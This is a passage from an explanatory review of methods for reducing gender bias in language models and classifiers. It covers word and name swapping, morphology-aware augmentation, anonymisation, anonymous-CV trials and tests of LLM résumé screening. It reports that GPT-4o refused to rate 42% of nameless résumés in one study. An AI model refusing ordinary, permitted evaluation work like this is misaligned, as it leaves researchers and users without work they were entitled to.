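Bias fell by about two-thirds in both coreference systems, with almost no change in F1. In the language model, the plain swap worked much better than the grammar-aware one, probably because the latter skips sentences about named people. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, barely rose. Lu and colleagues also found that bias grew during training on the original data as the models got better at their task, and that augmentation limited this growth.

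These results are strong, but the test swaps the same words that the augmentation swapped in the training data. Lu and colleagues expected plain swapping to do well for this reason. The test cannot detect bias associated with words that are not swapped, such as "children".

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, measured statistical bias in Bias in Bios by the ordinary TPR gap, and causal bias by the gap between each biography and a gender-swapped version. When they fine-tuned BERT and a related model, ALBERT, on augmented biographies, the causal gap fell almost to zero for every occupation, but the ordinary TPR gap did not shrink significantly.

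They showed why with a bag-of-words classifier. When they set the weight of every gender word to zero, the gap between original and swapped biographies was exactly zero, because the classifier could not tell them apart. But the ordinary gap remained for most occupations. Chen and colleagues reduced both gaps by resampling the biographies before swapping.

*FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) seems to contradict this. Swapping words and names in Bias in Bios cut the ordinary TPR gap of its BERT classifier from 13.3 to 5.5 points and raised accuracy from 91.2% to 92.5%. But the paper merged the 28 occupations into two classes, male-dominated and female-dominated, and sampled the training data so that women made up only 12% of one class. A classifier trained on such skewed data probably relies on pronouns and names much more than one trained on the full dataset, so neutralising them helps more.

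### "What if this person were a man?"

Swapping the gendered words in Nancy's biography gives a biography of a man called James, with the same degree, two children and way of describing himself. As with De-Arteaga and colleagues' swap test, this does not show how a model would treat the biography Nancy would have written if she were a man. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) gives an example in which a mother of two who works as a software engineer becomes a father of two, with the rest of the sentence unchanged.

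*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Applying this definition requires a theory of what else about the person would have been different. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) discusses a man applying for a loan. Changing "man" to "woman" on the form would be enough if gender were unrelated to his other features, but gender affects job opportunities, so his female counterpart's finances would probably be different too.

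Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that such questions have no answer until someone decides which facts to hold fixed, and that different choices can give contradictory answers. For example, the classifier trained on the 400 biographies labels a female surgeon a nurse if she mentions her children. If her male counterpart also mentions children, he is labelled a nurse too, and the classifier seems fair. If he mentions them only as often as male surgeons do, he has a 90% chance of being labelled a surgeon, and the classifier seems unfair.

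Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise the deeper objection that sex is not a separate trait that can be switched on its own. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. Within departments the difference largely disappeared, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A standard causal analysis treats the choice of department as an effect of sex, which the analyst can hold fixed while changing sex alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society.

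*Counterfactual Fairness* offers a partial defence, arguing that a chain of causes can plausibly lead from sex to an unequal outcome even if nobody can change a person's sex in practice. Developers do not have to settle this dispute before they swap words, because two CVs that differ only in names and pronouns should receive the same score either way, and that is worth training for. But they should not present equal scores as evidence that a woman would have fared as well as a man.

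In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) tried to change more than the explicit gender markers. They used a model to convert each biography into a vector, shifted the men's vectors to match the average and spread of the women's, and did the reverse for the women's. A second model turned the shifted vectors back into text. Words such as "maternal" became more common in biographies changed from male to female, and "developer" in those changed from female to male. A male lawyer became "Ms. Barry", who handled family law and child custody, and many doctors' titles changed from "Dr." to "Ms".

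Adding the most strongly altered copies to the training data reduced the root-mean-square TPR gap from 14.3 to 10.6 points, while accuracy fell from 86.4% to 85.8%. Deleting the explicit markers reduced the gap to 11.2 points. Avitan and colleagues did not test ordinary word swapping, so the added benefit of altering proxies is unknown.

The invented corpus shows why altering them could help. If 40% of the "she" copies and 10% of the "he" copies mentioned children, the same rates as for the real women and men, a biography with "children" would have a 50% chance of being about a surgeon. But a program would have to invent children for some people and erase those of others. It could also invent facts relevant to the job, as it did with the lawyer's specialism.

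### Swapping names

Exempting named people from swapping makes sense for Queen Elizabeth but works badly for biographies. If all 200 biographies named their subjects, the program would swap nothing. The doubled corpus would contain two identical copies of each text, and a biography that used "she" would still have an 18% chance of describing a surgeon. Hall Maudslay and colleagues warn that such duplication could even strengthen the stereotype, for example by repeating a text that calls Tom a powerful executive.

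They therefore swapped first names too. They took the 2,500 most common names for each gender from American social security records. For each name, they noted how many people of its main gender and how many of the other gender had it. An algorithm then paired female names with male ones so that the names in each pair were as similar as possible on both counts.

Names need to be matched by both frequency and how strongly they indicate gender. Matching by frequency alone could pair Taylor with John, and changing a man called Taylor to John would not change his gender. Matching only by how strongly a name indicates gender could pair the very common James with the rare Sybil. Most of the Sybils in the edited corpus would then be former Jameses, and the name would become associated with the contexts in which men appear. The program also used named-entity recognition, which identifies names in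 text, to avoid swapping words such as "rose" and "mark" when they are not names.

A list of American names has limits. Stańczak and Augenstein point out that Andrea is a man's name in Italian but a woman's in English, German and Spanish, and that many Chinese and Turkish first names are gender-neutral.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the method on word embeddings they trained on news articles and Wikipedia. They checked whether the 1,000 words most strongly associated with gender before treatment still fell into a male and a female cluster afterwards. Substitution with name swapping reduced the match between clusters and gender by 58% for the news articles and 39% for Wikipedia. A rival method, which removes a "gender direction" from finished embeddings, reduced it by only 11% and 1%, even with the same 5,000 names.

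The swap leaves gender-neutral words in place, but it can still weaken their association with gender in an embedding. A word like "children" acquires its association with women largely by appearing near "she" and women's names, and the swap balances these nearby words between male and female. In the 400 biographies, "children" also predicts the label directly, and the swap does not affect that. Even in the embeddings, much of the association survived. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words could still tell whether 4,000 others had been associated with men or women, with 88.9% accuracy for Wikipedia.

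### Wrong words and impossible people

Swapping words from a list can cause errors in real texts. When Tokpo and Calders ran Hall Maudslay and colleagues' program on Bias in Bios, it changed a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into a man's "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". It also described one man as having taught "herself" programming, because "herself" was missing from the list, and another as having won the Miss Earth pageant.

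Some word pairs are harmful even when the program applies them correctly. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress", so the plain swap turns "She is a manager" into "He is a manageress". Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this pair preserves a male meaning of "manager" that the word has largely lost. The list also pairs "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", which changes the job as well as the gender.

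Other words have no partner. "She gave birth to twins" becomes "He gave birth to twins", and Hall Maudslay and colleagues mention "breastfeed" and "uterus" as similar cases. Such sentences can be true, since some transgender men give birth, but they are unusual. A developer can keep the copy, drop it or rewrite it as "He became the father of twins". Keeping it probably does little harm to an occupation classifier, which only has to learn that the pronoun is irrelevant to the job. A text-generating model trained on such copies could reproduce their errors.

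Historical people raise the same problem. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a coreference test built partly from gender-swapped texts, treats a swapped text as invalid if it contradicts common knowledge, for example by changing a historical person's gender. When Tokpo and Calders asked ChatGPT for swapped texts, it often left the names of public figures unchanged. This kept the texts closer to the facts but sometimes made them incoherent. They advise caution with swapped data wherever factual accuracy is essential.

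Word pairs also leave out people who are neither men nor women. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) created training sentences with singular "they" for a grammar correction system. A third copy of each biography could use "they" in the same way for occupation prediction, but the program would also have to change verbs, since "she has" becomes "they have".

### Languages in which other words must agree

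In many languages, swapping a noun's gender also means changing other words to agree with it. The Spanish for "the skilled engineer" is "el ingeniero experto" for a man and "la ingeniera experta" for a woman. A program that swaps only the noun produces "el ingeniera experto", which is ungrammatical. Hebrew marks gender on verbs too.

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, solved much of this problem in four steps. Their program analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must change, and writes those words in their new forms. The third step uses a probability model:

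Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) × ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

m is the sequence of grammatical tags, such as "masculine singular", and p contains the parts of speech. T is a tree that links each word i to the word j it depends on, and ℓ is the type of link. The product runs over all the links. ψ is high when two linked words agree as the language requires. φ is higher for a word's existing tag than for any other, which discourages unnecessary changes. Once the program has fixed "ingeniera" as feminine, the most probable tags for the article and the adjective are feminine too, while the verb "es" stays the same.

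Native speakers converted 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand for comparison. Excluding the noun itself, the program produced the right form for 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. Simple agreement rules did almost as well, at 86% and 84%, because most words need no change. Of the tags that needed to change, the program found about 74% in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. It often failed with phrases such as "an engineer and a writer", changing only the first noun because it could not detect that both referred to the same person.

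Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages, with and without added copies. They compared how probable the models found masculine and feminine versions of phrases such as "the good engineer". The table gives the logarithms of the probabilities in Spanish, where a number closer to zero means a more probable phrase:

| Training text | "El ingeniero bueno" | "La ingeniera buena" | "El ingeniera bueno" (ungrammatical) |
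|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −27.63 | −31.34 | −32.22 |
| With noun-only swaps | −27.80 | −31.65 | −27.06 |
| With full agreement | −28.50 | −30.46 | −33.49 |

Swapping the noun and making the other words agree with it reduced the difference between the masculine and feminine phrases from 3.71 to 1.96. Swapping only the noun gave a difference of 3.85 and made the ungrammatical phrase the most probable of the three. Across all the nouns tested, the full method reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, with factors ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

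*Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) augments translation data more simply, by swapping the gendered words in the English sentences and translating the result with an existing system. This needs no grammatical model of each language, but the translations may contain the system's own gender errors.

### Rewriting the copies with a language model

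Language models can now correct many of these mistakes. Tokpo and Calders trained one to produce fluent swapped texts. It turned "Miss Earth" into "Mr Earth", as ChatGPT did, whereas Llama 3 8B produced "Mister Hero". But the better text did little for fairness. The TPR gap in their two-class task was 4.4 or 5.7 points, depending on the version, compared with 5.5 for ordinary word and name swapping.

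*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger model to improve the training data for a smaller one. A program uses a list to swap the gendered words in a sentence, and Llama 3 8B then rewrites the sentence with more context. The program estimates how uncertain the small model is about the result by sampling several rewordings, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how widely the probability is spread across the groups. It discards the 30% of sentences with the highest uncertainty and fine-tunes the small model on the rest.

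They applied this to news commentary and tested the models with two sets of sentences about gender stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The bias scores in the table are the percentage of cases in which a model prefers the stereotyped option, so 50 is ideal. The fluency score shows how often it prefers a meaningful option to a meaningless one.

| Model and training | Fluency | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias |
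|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no debiasing | 79.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| BERT, word-list swap | 68.4 | 58.6 | 55.0 |
| BERT, context-aware swap | 78.7 | 57.8 | 53.4 |
| GPT-2, no debiasing | 77.5 | 63.2 | 51.5 |
| GPT-2, word-list swap | 69.6 | 57.3 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2, context-aware swap | 75.3 | 56.1 | 50.8 |

The context-aware method improves on word-list swapping mainly in fluency. Word-list swapping lowered BERT's fluency score by 11.5 points, and the context-aware method recovered about 10 of them. For GPT-2, it recovered almost 6 of the 8 points lost. It reduced bias by at most 1.5 points more than the word list did, and on CrowS-Pairs the word list did slightly better for GPT-2. Parihar and colleagues did not test a version in which Llama rewrote the sentences without swapping gender, so it is unclear how much of the recovered fluency came simply from training on well-written text.

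When they fine-tuned the debiased models further to predict occupations from Bias in Bios, the context-aware method did no better than the word list on the TPR gap. Training on the news sentences could not break the link between "children" and nursing in the biographies. Chen and colleagues found a similar limit with Zari, a version of ALBERT pre-trained with counterfactual augmentation. After ordinary fine-tuning on biographies, Zari had larger gaps on both measures than a model fine-tuned on augmented biographies. A developer who wants a fairer occupation classifier should therefore augment the biographies themselves, even if the underlying model has already been trained on other augmented text.

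## Anonymisation: replacing names with placeholders

Swapping names is awkward because every name needs a well-matched partner. Anonymisation avoids this problem by replacing names with placeholders. It leaves pronouns, titles and gendered nouns unchanged.

Scrubbing the sentence "Mr Tom Lee lives in Leeds with his daughter" with the 2019 list gives "Lee lives in Leeds with daughter", which keeps the surname and the city. Anonymisation gives "Mr E1 E2 lives in E3 with his daughter", which hides both, but "Mr" and "his" still show that the subject is a man.

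Outside this research, "anonymisation" usually means protecting privacy by preventing readers from identifying someone, which also requires removing phone numbers, e-mail addresses and sometimes unusual combinations of facts. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a CV-sorting tool already in use, found that the tool removed every e-mail address from 300 CVs but only 87.9% of phone numbers and 96.6% of surnames. Each missed surname could compromise someone's privacy, but a few leftover names in training data matter little for debiasing unless they come mostly from one group. That can happen. Before the auditors fixed it, the tool missed names with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace", and initials are more common in some cultures than in others.

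Coreference resolution requires placeholders that stay consistent within a document. Zhao and colleagues gave each name the same placeholder throughout, so "Barack Obama" became "E1 E2" and a later "Obama" became "E2". The system can use the repeated "E2" as a clue that both mentions may refer to the same person. Using a new placeholder each time would remove that clue, and deleting the names would remove the mentions the system has to link.

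### What a name reveals

A first name usually reveals gender, though how it does so depends on the language. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports a Japanese test that used names chosen by their final sound and final written character, which together are the strongest known sign of gender in Japanese names. Surnames can also reveal gender. Stańczak and Augenstein note that Slavic surnames often have different endings for women and men.

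Names also carry information about ethnicity and social position. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African American-sounding ones. The study found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names. In India, surnames can indicate caste, and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that when language models invented names for people in various occupations, they used surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes less often than other surnames. First names also go in and out of fashion, so they roughly indicate a person's age.

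One placeholder hides all of this at once, without the attribute labels that balancing needs or the paired names that swapping needs.

### Anonymisation and swapping on WinoBias

Zhao and colleagues anonymised the OntoNotes training texts with an automatic name finder, then made gender-swapped copies and trained on both versions. They also reduced bias in the outside resources the systems relied on. These were word embeddings for a neural system and, for an older system built on hand-designed features, lists of how often phrases refer to men and women.

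The table gives the F1 difference (pro-stereotypical minus anti-stereotypical) on the development half of WinoBias, separately for Type 1 sentences, which require world knowledge, and the easier Type 2 sentences.

| System | Changes | Type 1 | Type 2 | F1 on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | None | 76.0 − 49.4 = 26.6 | 88.7 − 75.2 = 13.5 | 67.7 |
| Neural | Anonymisation | 73.5 − 51.2 = 22.3 | 86.3 − 70.3 = 16.0 | 66.4 |
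| Neural | Anonymisation and resources | 67.2 − 59.3 = 7.9 | 81.4 − 82.3 = −0.9 | 66.5 |
| Neural | Anonymisation and swapping | 65.1 − 59.2 = 5.9 | 86.5 − 83.7 = 2.8 | 66.2 |
| Neural | All three | 63.9 − 62.8 = 1.1 | 81.3 − 83.4 = −2.1 | 66.3 |
| Feature-based | None | 66.7 − 56.0 = 10.7 | 73.0 − 57.4 = 15.6 | 61.7 |
| Feature-based | Anonymisation | 65.9 − 56.8 = 9.1 | 72.0 − 58.5 = 13.5 | 61.3 |
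| Feature-based | Anonymisation and resources | 61.8 − 62.0 = −0.2 | 67.1 − 63.5 = 3.6 | 61.2 |
| Feature-based | Anonymisation and swapping | 65.0 − 57.3 = 7.7 | 72.8 − 63.2 = 9.6 | 61.0 |
| Feature-based | All three | 62.3 − 60.4 = 1.9 | 71.1 − 68.6 = 2.5 | 61.0 |

(The paper prints 21.3 instead of 22.3 for the anonymised neural system, but its own two scores give 22.3.)

Anonymisation did little by itself. In the neural system, it narrowed the Type 1 difference by 4 points but widened the Type 2 difference by 2.5, so the average of the two fell by only about 1 point. Adding swapped copies lowered that average by another 15 points. In the feature-based system, anonymisation lowered the average by about 2 points and swapping by another 3. Correcting the lists lowered it far more than either.

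This is unsurprising because WinoBias sentences contain no names. They test whether a system connects "she" with "secretary", and anonymised training text still contains both words. Anonymisation also accounts for most of the neural system's small loss on OntoNotes, probably because names are useful for working out who "she" refers to in ordinary text.

The full combination also worked on the other half of WinoBias, where the neural system's differences fell from 27.2 to 2.1 for Type 1 and from 11.3 to 0.4 for Type 2. But Zhao and colleagues never tested swapping without anonymisation, so we cannot tell from their results whether swapping needs the placeholders. Orgad and colleagues later tested the two edits separately, and anonymisation alone again failed to reduce bias.

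Placeholders also allowed Zhao and colleagues to swap the genders in the anonymised OntoNotes development texts and compare F1 before and after. F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9 for the neural system and from 61.3 to 60.3 for the feature-based one. Ordinary text apparently contains enough other clues that stereotypes rarely affect the answer, whereas the WinoBias sentences are deliberately written without them.

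### Placeholders in the 200 biographies

Suppose each of the 200 invented biographies also gives its subject's first name. Anonymisation hides the name but not the pronoun, so P(surgeon | "she") stays at 18%, and a classifier that relies on the pronoun still has a TPR gap of −100 points for surgeons.

The result would be different if the 200 texts were CVs. People rarely refer to themselves as "he" or "she" in a CV, so the name at the top is often the only explicit marker of gender. Replacing it would have the same effect as scrubbing. The classifier would have to rely on "children", and the gap would shrink to −30 points. Removing names is therefore a more plausible remedy in hiring than in biographies or news.

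### The French trial of anonymous CVs

In 2006, France passed a law requiring firms with more than 50 employees to recruit from anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a randomised trial of the idea, run with the public employment service, Pôle Emploi. The service invited larger firms that had asked it to preselect applicants, and 62% agreed to take part. For each vacancy, an agent chose suitable applicants, and the firm was randomly assigned to receive either ordinary or anonymous CVs.

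J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, reports that the anonymous CVs left out name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. The trial therefore tested removing many personal details, not just names. It followed 1,268 applicants for 598 vacancies, and counted candidates as minority if they were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood.

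Firms interviewed as many people as before, but fewer of them were minority candidates. With anonymous CVs, minority candidates' interview rate went from 2.4 to 13 percentage points below that of other candidates, and the gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that minority candidates' chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while that of other candidates rose from one in eight to one in six.

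Behaghel and colleagues attribute this partly to which firms took part. Those that volunteered were already more favourable to minority candidates than those that declined, so there was less discrimination for anonymity to prevent. Anonymity also removed context. Minority candidates more often had gaps in their employment history, and the volunteer firms seem to have overlooked such gaps when they knew a candidate came from a disadvantaged background. Without that knowledge, they judged everyone's gaps equally harshly.

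The government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results. However, J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* warns that a compulsory scheme might work differently, because it would include firms that do discriminate. A pilot in Helsinki supports this. Kanninen and Kiviholma's *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* found that the city hired more applicants with foreign names when it made applications for some job titles anonymous. It also found signs of self-selection once managers could choose whether to take part. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of trials in several countries, concludes that anonymity can prevent discrimination in the first round of screening.

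### From employers to classifiers

A classifier does not volunteer for a trial, but it can lose context in the same way. Suppose that a classifier learns from 100 majority and 100 minority applicants whether someone is suitable for a job, and accepts anyone whose chance is above 50%. Employment gaps are more common among minority applicants and say less about their suitability:

| Applicants | Number | Suitable | Trained with names | Trained without names |
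|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, no gap | 90 | 54 (60%) | Accepted | Accepted |
| Majority, gap | 10 | 2 (20%) | Rejected | Rejected |
| Minority, no gap | 60 | 36 (60%) | Accepted | Accepted |
| Minority, gap | 40 | 22 (55%) | Accepted | Rejected |

If names reveal the group, the classifier can learn that a gap matters only for majority applicants. Without names, it learns one rule for everyone. Only 24 of the 50 people with a gap are suitable (48%), so it rejects all 50. The TPR falls from 100% to 62% for minority applicants and stays at 96% for majority applicants.

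This holds only if the classifier can interpret a gap differently depending on the name, and if the labels record who was really suitable. A fine-tuned language model can make that distinction, but a bag-of-words classifier cannot, because it gives each word one fixed weight. If the labels record the choices of prejudiced recruiters, names help the classifier reproduce the prejudice, and removing them should help, as scrubbing did with the deliberately biased CV scores in FairCVdb.

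The French firms, by contrast, had formed their views of employment gaps from CVs with names, and worked without names only when making decisions. The closest equivalent is a model trained on ordinary CVs and then given anonymous ones in use. This model has not learned a new rule for anonymous applicants, and a developer cannot predict from the training data alone how it will treat them.

### Language models that screen CVs

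Recent tests of language models also changed or removed names only when the model was making a decision. They measure how much a model relies on names, not how fine-tuning on anonymised text would affect it.

The direction of the bias has changed since 2023. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 models would invite candidates to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, and four had no significant gap. In a similar test of gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men and most of the others favoured women.

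Removing names would therefore have helped Black applicants with the 2023 model, but with most of the later models it would take away a small advantage, much as it did for minority candidates in France. The effect can also differ between two questions about the same person. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model was more likely to hire a candidate with a woman's name but recommended lower pay for her.

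To test name removal directly, Hoffstedde and colleagues had five models rate 60 Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10, each under 12 male and 12 female names and with a placeholder instead of a name. Women's names raised the overall rating by 0.16 points on average. Telling the models to ignore name and gender made no significant difference. In a joint analysis of the named and nameless ratings, using a placeholder cut the advantage of women's names from 0.139 to almost nothing.

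The design guaranteed that last result, because without the name the two versions of each résumé were identical. It confirms that the name caused the difference in ratings, but real women's and men's CVs differ in other ways. The placeholder also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to rate 42% of the nameless candidates, so Hoffstedde and colleagues had to leave the model out of the comparison. Developers should check that a model accepts the placeholders before relying on them.

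Models easily pick up the clues that remain after names are removed, but researchers disagree about how much these clues affect decisions. In Tan and colleagues' study of Singapore résumés without names, those with hobbies and languages typical of Chinese men did best overall, and those suggesting Malay or Indian women tended to do worst. When only the stated languages differed, all four models tested most often preferred the version associated with Chinese applicants.

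Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave every Australian résumé the same language entry and varied only the text about community work, activities and interests. Nine models still identified the intended ethnic background in 76% of cases, but the average suitability scores of minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. When Chen and Xiao forced the models to choose between two résumés, they found a large apparent bias, but the models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first, and the bias vanished when ties were allowed.

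The two studies' results differ partly because they measure shortlisting differently. Both allowed ties, but Tan and colleagues measured how often a group's résumés reached the top score for a job, so a candidate could miss the shortlist by losing one point. By this measure, the best- and worst-placed groups were 6 to 7 percentage points apart on average. Chen and Xiao tried the same measure and found it too noisy to rank the groups reliably. Small differences in score matter most when an employer interviews only the top few candidates.

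*Prioritize, Don't Decide* audited a CV-scoring tool and found that names had little effect. Changing the name at the top of a CV moved its score by about 0.6 points out of 100, roughly as much as changing the phone number. At most one of the 300 CVs moved into or out of the top group as a result. Hiding affiliations had about twice the effect on scores, even though the institutions were invented and had no prestige.

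Affiliations are the hardest case for anonymisation, because it replaces the names of organisations as well as people. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took otherwise anonymous résumés and added an affiliation with an alumni group from either a historically Black institution, such as Howard University, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models' decisions showed racial bias, which shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race. A placeholder would hide this clue to the applicant's race, but on a real résumé it would also hide where the applicant had studied, which an employer may have good reason to consider.

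## The methods side by side on the same fairness metrics

Most studies test one or two of the four methods and choose their own metrics, so it is hard to tell whether, for example, scrubbing works better than augmentation. Orgad and colleagues came closest to a full comparison in 2022. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on edited and unedited data for two tasks, repeated each run with ten random seeds, and scored the models on nine bias metrics for one task and ten for the other.

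Scrubbing and balancing were tested only on occupation prediction, and anonymisation and augmentation only on coreference resolution. Since no method was in both experiments, the results give two separate rankings. For example, the summed TPR gaps of 2.02 with scrubbing and 2.04 with augmentation can't be meaningfully compared, because the first comes from 28 occupations in real biographies and the second from the 40 occupations in WinoBias's artificial sentences.

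### Scrubbing and balancing on biographies

The test set for occupation prediction had equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. In the table, the TPR and FPR gaps are sums over all 28 occupations, and 1.00 stands for 100 percentage points.

| Training data | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.1% | 2.39 | 0.075 | 0.33 | 9.45 |
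| Oversampling | 85.2% | 2.15 | 0.085 | 0.31 | 8.32 |
| Subsampling | 86.1% | 1.60 | 0.030 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| Scrubbing | 85.1% | 2.02 | 0.057 | 0.30 | 4.93 |

Subsampling had the best score on every bias metric without lowering accuracy. It reduced the average TPR gap per occupation from 8.5 points to 5.7, while scrubbing reduced it to 7.2. A second model, DeBERTa, showed similar trends.

Orgad and colleagues explain that scrubbing leaves the remaining signs of gender correlated with occupation, whereas subsampling weakens that correlation.

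Oversampling aims for the same balance but did much worse, and it significantly widened the FPR gap. Orgad and colleagues suggest that repeating the same few biographies encourages the model to learn accidental correlations from them. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only the final layer, which has about 21,500 weights instead of 120 million and so can memorise far less:

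| Training data, RoBERTa unchanged | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 82.4% | 3.09 | 0.087 |
| Oversampling | 81.5% | 1.55 | 0.041 |
| Subsampling | 83.1% | 1.62 | 0.027 |
| Scrubbing | 80.7% | 3.15 | 0.112 |

Here oversampling halved the TPR gap, subsampling reduced it slightly less, and scrubbing did not help. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on how much of the model the developer trains.

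The test also favoured subsampling, because Orgad and colleagues subsampled the test set by the same rule. Its mix of occupations therefore matched that of the subsampled training data but not that of the other training sets. This may explain why subsampling did not reduce accuracy. The match probably matters less for the TPR gap, which compares women and men within one occupation.

Baksi and colleagues found the opposite ranking with BERT, possibly because they scrubbed a longer list of 75 words, a much stronger edit than the scrubbing in the table. If they re-sampled by repeating biographies, their result would also be close to the weak oversampling result.

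### Anonymisation and augmentation on WinoBias

For coreference, Orgad and colleagues trained on OntoNotes and tested on all of WinoBias, combining its two sentence types.

| Training data | F1 on OntoNotes | F1 difference | TPR gap | FPR gap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76.4 | 6.63 | 4.88 | 0.120 | 8.68 |
| Anonymisation | 76.5 | 7.26 | 4.87 | 0.128 | 8.82 |
| Augmentation | 77.2 | 2.30 | 2.04 | 0.050 | 1.67 |
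| Both | 77.2 | 2.42 | 2.01 | 0.049 | 1.56 |

Augmentation cut the F1 difference by about two-thirds. It also slightly improved performance on ordinary text, perhaps because it doubles the training data. Anonymisation alone made no significant difference to any score in the table. Combining it with augmentation did no better than augmentation alone, so augmentation does not need anonymisation, at least on WinoBias.

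WinoBias is an unusually favourable test for augmentation, because its paired sentences differ only in the pronoun and contain few proxies for gender such as "children". Augmentation's 58% cut in the summed TPR gap on WinoBias is therefore no evidence that it would beat subsampling, which cut the gap by 33% on real biographies.

### All four methods on the 200 biographies

The invented corpus can provide the common ranking of methods that the experiments lack. The table sums the TPR gaps for surgeons and nurses, in percentage points. The classifier always picks the more likely occupation. It can use only the pronoun and "children" in the first two columns of results, and can also use "operates" in the last two. "Operates" appears in 80% of surgeons' biographies and in none of the nurses'.

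| Edit | TPR gap | Accuracy | TPR gap with "operates" | Accuracy with "operates" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85% | 120 | 93% |
| Anonymisation | 200 | 85% | 120 | 93% |
| Scrubbing | 60 | 60.5% | 0 | 90% |
| Augmentation | 60 | 60.5% | 0 | 90% |
| Balancing | 0 | 50% | 0 | 90% |

Balancing is the fairest method when the text contains little evidence of the person's occupation, but only because the classifier can only guess. When the evidence is good, scrubbing, augmentation and balancing do equally well. Real biographies fall between these cases, and the methods should differ less where the occupations are easy to tell apart.

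### Scrubbing and augmentation on the same texts

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, tested scrubbing and augmentation on the same two tasks. One was predicting occupation, using the seven occupations in Bias in Bios with the highest share of women and the seven with the highest share of men. The other was detecting toxic comments, where gender meant the gender of the people a comment was about. The researchers scrubbed or swapped first names and a long list of gendered words.

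Besides the TPR and FPR gaps, they measured how much the predicted probability changed on average when they swapped the gender words in a test text. These are the results for BERT-large, in percentage points:

| Task | Training data | TPR gap | FPR gap | Change after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Unedited | 13.5 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Occupations | Scrubbing | 12.5 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Occupations | Augmentation | 12.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
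| Toxic comments | Unedited | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Toxic comments | Scrubbing | 2.6 | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| Toxic comments | Augmentation | 2.7 | 6.5 | 1.0 |

On occupations, scrubbing and augmentation each narrowed the TPR gap by only about one point, less than the error margins of two to three points. Augmentation looks far better than scrubbing only on the swap test, which changes the same words that augmentation changed in the training data. Chen and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds of metric.

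Both methods helped more with toxic comments, where scrubbing cut the FPR gap by about a third and augmentation cut it by nearly half. Words such as "woman" are often central to these comments, so a model can rely on them more directly than in a biography.

Scrubbing was also riskier there. With another model, ALBERT-large, accuracy on comments about women fell from 89% to 79% after scrubbing, with an error margin of 14 points, which suggests that some training runs failed. After augmentation, it fell to 87%.

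### Placeholders or swapped names

Replacing names with placeholders gives different results when the test contains names. *Counter-GAP* compared two versions of augmentation on coreference. Both swapped the gendered words in OntoNotes, but one replaced names with placeholders while the other swapped men's names with women's names of similar frequency.

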